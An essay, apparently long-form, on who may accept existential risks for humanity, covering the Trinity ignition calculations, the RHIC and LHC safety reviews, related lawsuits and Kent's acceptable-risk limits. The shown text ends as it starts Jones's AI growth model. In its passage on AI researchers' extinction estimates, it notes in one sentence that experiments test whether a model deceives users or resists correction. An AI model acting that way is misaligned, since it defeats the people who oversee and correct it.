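# Who may accept existential risks on humanity's behalf

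## What it means to accept a risk for everyone

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives estimates of the energy released that range from about 18,000 to 21,000 tons of TNT. In 1942, some of the physicists working on the bomb had asked whether such a hot explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the planet and kill everyone. They calculated that it would not, and the work continued. Few people outside the project heard of the question until 1959.

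An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, the ignition question seems to have been the first case in which anyone seriously examined whether a scientific project carried such a risk (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). Particle colliders later raised similar worries, and advanced AI raises them now. In each case, someone decides for everyone else whether to take the risk.

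### How the air might have caught fire

Edward Teller raised the question in the summer of 1942, at a meeting J. Robert Oppenheimer had called in Berkeley to review the theory of the bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the Los Alamos laboratory, lists nine people present. Much of the discussion concerned another weapon that Teller had in mind. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller wanted to use the heat from one to fuse light nuclei, which also releases energy. His chosen fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. But air also consists of fairly light nuclei, mostly nitrogen.

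Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so at ordinary temperatures two nitrogen nuclei practically never get close enough to react. At extreme temperatures some would. They could then regroup into magnesium and helium, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, and give off up to 17.7 million electron volts, millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two molecules. If enough of that energy stayed in the surrounding air, the air would heat up and react in its turn. Working against this is a leak: hot electrons give off X-rays, the air is transparent to them, and the energy escapes. Everything therefore turns on a ratio, which the physicists named the safety factor:

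safety factor = rate at which the hot air loses energy ÷ rate at which the reactions produce it

Above 1 the reaction dies out. Below 1 it spreads.

Teller did this calculation in a classified report with two Los Alamos colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Where they lacked a value, they chose a dangerous one, assuming for instance that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their physical size allows. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Reaching the dangerous temperatures would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than a thousand cubic metres, according to the report's abstract (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). In a fireball of that size, the scattering of light by fast electrons would drain off still more energy.

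They allowed for a distant chance, Kent points out, that the burning could spread in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it.

### What the physicists knew before the test

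The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, but writers sometimes get the order wrong. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), for example, quotes the report's closing call for more work and then says that the project went ahead with the test anyway. The people at Trinity had only earlier, rougher material to rely on.

The first estimate they had was Hans Bethe's, from 1942. Bethe, who went on to lead the theory division at Los Alamos, was an authority on fusion in stars. According to John Lestone of Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe worked on the problem for an hour, then came back and said "rubbish". In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Konopinski then did a fuller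 calculation, which Teller's account in Time's *The Work of Many Men* places after Los Alamos opened in 1943.

The best evidence of what that early work contained is the official history. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, signed his preface on 6 August 1946, about a week before the date on the report. He may have seen a draft, but he dates the calculation to "the early period of the project". He reports that at an assumed temperature of three million electron volts, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about a hundred times what the theorists thought they needed to ignite deuterium, and an even larger multiple of the temperature of a fission bomb.

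Before the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" at the time. Teller conceded something similar in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Bethe rejected the idea that there had been a risk. He told Horgan that his only worry on the morning of the test was that the bomb would fail, since he had helped to design its initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction.

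Bethe's argument about nitrogen is the stronger one. The calculation already used the highest reaction rate that theory permitted, so a measurement could hardly have made the danger look greater unless the theory was wrong. When physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the rate in the 1950s, it was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. But no measurement of nitrogen could rule out a mistake in the reasoning or a process that nobody had thought of. In 1945, careful people could reasonably have disagreed about how much weight to give those possibilities.

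### Compton's three in a million

Oppenheimer took Teller's question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for the physics of the bomb. Compton was on holiday in Michigan, and Oppenheimer went there by train to talk to him in private. The conversation became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described it in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In one of the famous passages quoted by Inside Science, Compton says it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In another, Buck reports that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the figure was slightly lower and the project continued.

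The two statements seem to conflict. Taken literally, the first rules out taking any chance, but in the second he says what chance he would take.

Sources disagree about whether Compton really said this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. Compton lived until 1962 and could easily have corrected a story that had him gambling with the human race, but as far as Kent knows, he never tried.

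The number has no visible source. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to calculate one. In April 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier blamed Buck instead.

Even if Bethe was right, his objection applies to only one of the two claims in Buck's sentence. The first, that the chance of ignition was a little under three in a million, is a risk assessment, a factual judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Bethe was as well placed as anyone alive to say that it was wrong. The second, that this chance was small enough to accept, is a risk acceptance, a value judgement that a risk of a given size may be taken. Nuclear physics cannot determine what chance is acceptable. Kent reasonably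 infers that Compton sincerely thought this was about the highest chance one could accept for the sake of the Allied bomb. No controversy followed the article. Its readers may have agreed with him, or few of them may have given it much thought fourteen years after the event.

### Who knew, and who had the right to decide

Insiders are the people who build, fund or closely supervise a risky project and have privileged knowledge of it or a stake in it. By every account, only insiders had a voice in the Trinity question. The theorists at Berkeley knew about it, and so did Compton, although Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton set the limit without the relevant evidence. James Conant, one of the senior civilians in charge of wartime research, also knew. He wrote after the test that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought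 for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. People around him had been joking about that possibility a few minutes before, and Fermi had offered to take bets.

Secrecy kept everyone else out. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) reprints a July 1942 letter in which Oppenheimer asked a colleague to hold knowledge of the group's interest in fusion to "the absolute minimum". Even the Oak Ridge experimenters of the 1950s were not told directly why their data were wanted. Families living near the test site, voters, most of Congress and the governments of neutral countries could hardly object to a danger from a project that officially did not exist.

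In Germany a garbled version of the question did reach the head of state. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would be certain to stop, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, the German bomb project stalled for other reasons, mainly because the scientists doubted that they could finish in time to affect the war. Hitler knew of the supposed danger and had the power to stop the work, yet hardly anyone would say that he was entitled to make that choice for mankind.

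He lacked legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, which is different from the power or skill to make it. Bethe had the skill, and Compton had power in 1942, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, had more of it by 1945. It is harder to say who had legitimacy. The United States had an elected government, and one can argue that its voters had entrusted it with running the war, including secret weapons. It is much less clear how a mandate from American voters could cover risking the lives of people in Brazil and Switzerland.

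### Four roles in one decision

A risky project involves people who estimate the risk, people who accept it, people who gain if the project succeeds and people who bear the harm if it fails. In a surgical operation, the surgeon estimates the risk, and the patient accepts it, hopes to gain from it and bears any harm. At the Trinity test, these roles were divided among different groups. A few theorists estimated the risk, and Compton and the leaders of the project accepted it. The United States and its allies stood to gain a weapon that might end the war, but everyone on earth bore the risk, including people in enemy and neutral countries.

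The theorists and the generals would have died along with everyone else. That gave them a strong reason to get the calculation right, though people can face the same danger as everyone else and still want the benefit much more. Some also had more than one role. Teller raised the concern, helped write the calculation that settled it, and pushed for a bigger bomb throughout.

Refusing the risk also had dangers. Compton and Oppenheimer believed that German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler, and according to Nautilus, this was why they pressed on while they tried to measure the risk. That was a weighty reason in 1942. But Germany had surrendered by July 1945, so the case for the test had to rest on the war with Japan and on whatever the United States hoped to do with the bomb afterwards.

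### Why extinction differs from other hazards

For Compton, ignition was a tail risk, an unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it can dominate the decision. Banks and nuclear reactors carry tail risks too, but most people survive when they fail, and many of the usual ways of controlling danger depend on that.

If a dam bursts, courts can make its owner compensate the victims, and that prospect makes owners more careful. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it, so a company or government that risks extinction faces no larger penalty than one that risks its own bankruptcy or defeat.

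Engineers also learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from this one. Even the planet's survival is very weak evidence that the test was safe. If one observer in 1945 was sure that ignition was impossible and another put its chance at three in a million, the first expected the planet to survive with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.999997. Its survival therefore favoured the first observer by a ratio of only 1 to 0.999997. If the second observer had put the chance as high as one in ten, the ratio would still have been only about 1.1 to 1. The Oak Ridge measurements provided much better evidence about ignition than the test did, because physicists could study the collisions of nuclei in a laboratory without endangering anyone. Some projects have dangers that nobody can safely test in parts.

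The people exposed also include many to whom no government involved has to answer. A state that licenses a chemical plant governs most of those who live near it, and they can vote, sue or move away. A risk to the whole species also reaches foreigners, who have no vote, and people not yet born, who would lose any chance of living. Philosophers disagree about how much weight possible future people should have. Häggström has some sympathy for giving them great weight, but he now regards them as "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the threat to people already alive is reason enough to act. The same holds for Trinity, where more than two billion living people had no say.

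Kent objects that the decision whether to accept such a risk has so far depended on the "personal risk criteria" of whichever scientists the people in charge chose to consult, and that these may match neither public opinion nor expert opinion on risk. Who has the right to accept the risk is a separate question from what goes wrong when only a few people decide. A body with the right to decide may choose badly, and a small group without that right may still choose well, as the Los Alamos theorists did on the physics of nitrogen.

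## How experts estimate an unprecedented risk

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but physicists assessing whether a new machine could destroy the planet have no past cases to count. Instead, they work out from theory whether the disaster could happen, and they look for places where something like the experiment has already happened naturally.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashed gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before its planned start, *Scientific American* published a letter asking about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it was not credible that RHIC would make any. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce strangelets, lumps of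 a new kind of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the possibility. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished by the end of September (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016).

### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. There is also a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have suggested that matter containing all three might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet would be a small lump of this matter. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for one to destroy the planet:

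1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge can be stable.
3. Collisions at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to do harm.
4. Such a strangelet survives the knocks that bring it to rest in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another until it has consumed the Earth.

The strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in the wall of the building. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and repeat the process. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the growing strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth and eventually absorb the whole planet, leaving a ball about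 100 metres in radius.

The Brookhaven panel thought that theory alone ruled out a strangelet disaster. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues give reasons against each condition for one in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the panel's report. Searches have found no stable strange matter. Small lumps of it should fall apart, and large ones are harder to make. A stable strangelet would almost certainly be positively charged. Strangelets are cold and gold collisions are extremely hot, so producing one at RHIC would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. On one model, which the panel considered very generous to the danger, a typical negatively charged strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would make about 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years, giving about a 2×10⁻³⁵ chance of producing one.

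Dar and his co-authors also found it very hard to imagine how a strangelet could form at RHIC. But they did not think theorists understood quarks well enough to settle the question, so they wanted evidence that did not depend on that understanding.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are particles that fly through space, some with far more energy than any collider can give them. The Moon has no air to shield it, so iron nuclei among the cosmic rays hit iron in its soil. The panel calculated that about 10²⁸ of these collisions had happened in 5 billion years at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator had reached. Most strangelets made this way would be moving so fast that they would break up before they stopped, so the panel counted only one collision in a million, or 10²² in total.

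Let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The expected number on the Moon is then 10²² × *p*. Since the Moon still exists, that number is unlikely to be much above 1, so *p* is at most about 10⁻²². For RHIC's ten years this gives:

risk < 2×10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2×10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion

The result is an upper limit on the risk. It depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as similar enough to those at RHIC, and the panel gave several versions.

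| Lunar collisions counted | Bound in the first version | Bound in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older machine's energy | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older machine's energy | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ |

Collisions that match RHIC's more closely are rarer. For nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy, the revised bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The panel trusted the top row most because they thought that strangelets were easier to make at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough.

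Dar and his co-authors saw a deeper problem. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, a fast nucleus strikes a stationary one, and the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some of the debris may be almost at rest. If strangelets formed only in that part of the debris, nearly all those made on the Moon would smash to pieces, while one made at RHIC might survive.

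Dar and colleagues turned instead to cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into new stars. A star that contained one would turn into strange matter and explode much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed many extra ones. Dar and colleagues concluded that the risk over RHIC's ten years was below 2×10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

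This argument has a gap too. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start growing at Brookhaven, yet still decay during the millions of years a star takes to form. The panel called such a combination highly contrived, but accepted that on worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined how the bounds could fail, and noted that these possible flaws did not affect the theoretical arguments.

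### "A comfortable margin of error"

The panel expressed much more confidence in the bounds in the first version of its report. According to Kent, that version described the second and third rows of the table as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The second row allowed a chance of one in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth.

In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the cause of the mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, then on the panel's figures cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so its survival looks very reassuring. But if RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the chance of there being none would be about 37 per cent. The Moon's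 survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but almost no evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

Dar and his co-authors made a similar slip when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the risk works out at 2×10⁻⁹ per year. If the true risk were that high, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

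The panel withdrew its wording after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, the panel says it does not attempt to decide what upper limit would be acceptable and does not consider the bounds central to the case for safety. Kent pointed out that the panel had originally made a different case. He accepted the revision as a scientific correction but not as a public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorisation again or tell the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

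These weak bounds don't show that RHIC is dangerous. They give the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk could be far smaller. Kent wrote that it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The panel had a strong argument from theory and a weaker one from the Moon, but mistakenly presented the weaker one as sufficient by itself. Kent's complaint about authorisation holds whether or not the machine was safe, because the officials who approved it had relied on reasons that the panel later withdrew.

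### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to think about how far to trust the theory. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has given P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, rather than P(X), the probability of catastrophe.

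A catastrophe can come about in two ways that exclude each other: with the argument sound, or with the argument flawed. The total probability is the sum of the two, and each part equals the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of catastrophe there:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose that the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then:

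P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. More careful physics would hardly change the total unless it also made a flaw less likely.

Some evidence supports the first of the two guesses. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals get. Physics may do better, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The errors can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The experts at Los Alamos who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb knew that the stakes were high, but in 1954 they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout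 killed a Japanese fisherman.

The second guess, P(X|not A), has much less support, and the answer depends on it. If it is one in ten, the total risk in the example rises to about 10⁻⁴. If it is one in a million, the total is only 2×10⁻⁹, about twice the report's estimate. A defender of RHIC could fairly argue for a very low value, since a mistake in a proof that strangelets cannot form does not make them likely to form. Ord and his co-authors admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula is therefore of little use for calculating a risk, but it shows why a very small estimate should not be taken at face value.

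When an estimate of a risk is moderate, doubt about the argument behind it could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the risk can hardly be any lower, so nearly any alternative estimate is higher.

The RHIC arguments did contain a flaw that the specialists had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even in a universe where such disasters are common, the remaining observers would see an intact Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

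The best remedy is a second, independent argument, because both would have to fail at once. Ord and his co-authors also suggest setting up a red team to show that there is a danger, while a blue team tries to assess the risk objectively.

### CERN's review and the lawsuits

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced the same worries about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management had already commissioned a report from outside experts in 2003. For an update it chose five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. They concluded there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

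Most of the public concern was about microscopic black holes, and physicists had several arguments that these posed no danger. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes. If it did make some, they should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has directly observed. If they did not evaporate, cosmic-ray collisions would have made them too, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where they have had no visible effect. Neutral ones might have passed straight through, but very dense stars such as white dwarfs would have stopped them, and those stars still exist. The white dwarf evidence also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, since people would be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

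Ord and his co-authors praised this layered approach but did not think the report should settle the matter, and wanted experts from outside theoretical physics to take part. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a number can describe the risk only if the argument behind it is right, and no one can be that sure of an argument.

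Opponents of the LHC lost everywhere they sued, mostly on grounds that had little to do with physics. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued under a US law that requires an environmental review before any "major Federal action". The US District Court for the District of Hawaii held in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) that the law did not apply. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

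In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because a speculative fear is not an injury that entitles someone to sue. It added that a ruling would not have affected CERN, which was not a party to the case. The European Court of Human Rights also refused to block the launch, as Swissinfo reported in *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*, though a claim about the right to life was still pending.

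A German woman living in Zurich went to Germany's constitutional court because she wanted her government, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy. The court agreed that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must practically exclude a harm of apocalyptic size (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). But it threw out her appeal because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen, as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported. Some of her supporting ideas were neither published nor worked out even in outline. The court reasoned that if the size of a feared disaster could excuse such gaps, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable catastrophe.

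The judges left the government to weigh the scientific opinions and checked only whether it had done so properly. CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states. So the physicists' own reviews remained the only detailed examination of whether the LHC was safe.

### Who has to prove what

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) defends a principle close to the German court's: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price connects this with the burden of proof. The prosecution has to prove its case in a criminal court because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. The burden is reversed in an emergency room, where doctors would rather admit many healthy people than send home one person who is having a heart attack. Wrongly dismissing a warning of extinction would be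 the worst error of all, so those who want to dismiss one need a far stronger case than those who want it investigated.

Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, to illustrate how far insiders can differ about risk. NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the same inquiry put it at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which showed that the engineers were roughly right. No such record could settle a dispute about a machine that might end the world the first time it failed.

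The obvious objection to Price's rule is known as "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands money and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the cost of paying. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point and gives two answers. The first is that, in practice, one has to consider the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. The second is that the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that worried researchers give are far from tiny.

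The second answer would not have helped with RHIC, where any risk was minute. Ord and his co-authors offer a better one for such cases. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The strangelet scenario had a plausible mechanism, since physicists could describe each step and say what evidence would count against it. That was enough to justify an investigation. Price's rule sets a low threshold for taking a danger seriously, but a project does not necessarily have to stop because its danger meets that threshold.

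### When the experts disagree

Price notes that there are major figures on both sides of the argument about extinction from AI, and surveys show wide disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

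These figures are judgements rather than measurements. One group of respondents was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question, although the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one. A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same inconsistency, so chance probably does not fully explain it. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, and AI has progressed very fast in the three years since. Researchers who are skilled at building AI systems also may not be good at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

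The disagreement about strangelets was easier to work on. Both groups of physicists used the same kind of cosmic-ray data and could identify exactly where they disagreed, for example over how fast a new strangelet would be moving, so later measurements could narrow the question. By 2008, CERN's reviewers had good grounds, based on data from RHIC itself, to expect even fewer strangelets at the LHC. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on the steps that would lead from today's systems to extinction or to safety. Experiments can show whether a particular model deceives its users or resists correction in a test, but estimating a probability of extinction from those results still requires judgement.

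The flawed-argument formula matters less here than it did for the colliders, because a one in a thousand chance of a hidden mistake barely changes an estimate of 5 per cent. The main problem is deciding which of the conflicting estimates to believe, and a survey cannot settle that. The survey does affect the burden of proof, even though many respondents may have written "5 per cent" to mean little more than "unlikely". Anyone who wants to treat the risk as smaller than one in a million has to explain why the typical researcher in the survey is wrong by a factor of more than 50,000.

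## How small the risk would have to be

Even if experts agreed on the size of a risk, someone would still have to decide whether it was small enough to accept. Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million. In 2003, Kent found that the question "seems never to have been seriously examined", so he tried to work out a limit himself.

Nobody can calculate such a limit without making value judgements. One has to decide, for instance, whether people not yet born count, and whether a tiny chance of killing everyone is better or worse than killing a few people for certain. Different answers can change the limit by a factor of millions.

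### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent measured risks by their expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Dar and his co-authors had used supernovae to argue that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2×10⁻⁸, and they called this bound safe. The world then had about 6 billion people:

2×10⁻⁸ × 6×10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

To one person, a risk of one in 50 million (2×10⁻⁸) is trivial, about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He guessed that most people would put the limit at ten deaths or fewer. He concluded that a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone would be at least as unacceptable as 120 certain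 deaths.

Kent used two principles of standard risk analysis to compare certain deaths with a gamble. The first is that rational people usually regard a gamble as no better than its average outcome, which is why they buy insurance. The second is that the death of N people is at least N times as bad as the death of one. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The principles do involve a value judgement. Someone could reasonably prefer the gamble, in which almost certainly nobody dies, to 120 certain deaths. But anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should find the gamble even less acceptable than Kent did.

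The 120 deaths come from an upper bound, so Kent's test is whether one would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

### From nuclear waste to 10⁻²²

For a limit that officials already used, Kent turned to British policy on burying radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million per year. An accident of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as his figure. He then asked what chance of killing everyone would give the same number of expected deaths:

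10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5×10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year

5×10⁻⁶ ÷ 6×10⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Per year, the supernova bound for RHIC is two million times higher.

This calculation counts only people who are already alive. Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown contemporary above an unknown successor, and the Board's guidelines also gave future people at least as much protection as present ones. He made a rough estimate of how many future lives were at stake by assuming that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years:

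10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is 10 million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² per year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial. It is hard to say who suffers the loss when people never come to exist.

Kent's limit also depends, less obviously, on how he read the waste policy. The Board's figures apply to the risk to each exposed person. If a machine had a one in a million chance per year of killing everybody, each person on Earth would face only the risk that the Board tolerated for people living near a waste site. The policy therefore gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ if one looks at the risk per person and 10⁻¹⁵ if one looks at total deaths, a billionfold difference. Kent looked at total deaths, which suits a worldwide hazard better, because a limit on the risk per person is the same whether the hazard would kill five people or six billion.

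### The objections Kent considered

Critics could object that Kent counted the harms and ignored the benefits. He partly agreed. Basic science has value, and the chance that RHIC would contribute to a discovery that saved many lives was well above 10⁻¹⁵. But he thought the 120-deaths argument already allowed for benefits, since people would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 bystanders even knowing its purpose. He also pointed out that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible, and RHIC's defenders had said the risk was negligible.

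Limits this strict might also rule out everyday activities. Häggström suggests that even crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If everyone on Earth crossed one street a day at that risk, the total risk would be about 3×10⁻¹⁸ per year, some 30,000 times Kent's stricter limit. But as with the dropped pencil, crossing a street is just as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, so Kent's limits make sense only for dangers with a specific mechanism. Kent thought physicists could have greatly reduced the RHIC bounds with more theoretical work and a gradual series of tests. He was willing to reconsider his policy if a consistent one proved impossible, but he wanted to see real examples first.

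Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", by which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, which gives a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent knew thoughtful people who found this test reasonable and others who found it irrational, and he agreed with the latter. He noted that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for arguing that it had barely changed the total number of deaths, since nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway. Asteroid impacts are also not inevitable, since people may learn to deflect asteroids.

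### Jones's trade between wealth and survival

A collider mainly offers knowledge. Advanced AI might make people much richer and help them live much longer, so economists have tried to weigh those gains against the danger directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Let *g* be the growth rate and *δ* the chance of extinction for each year of use. After *T* years:

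consumption per person: c = c₀e^(gT)

chance of having survived: e^(−δT)

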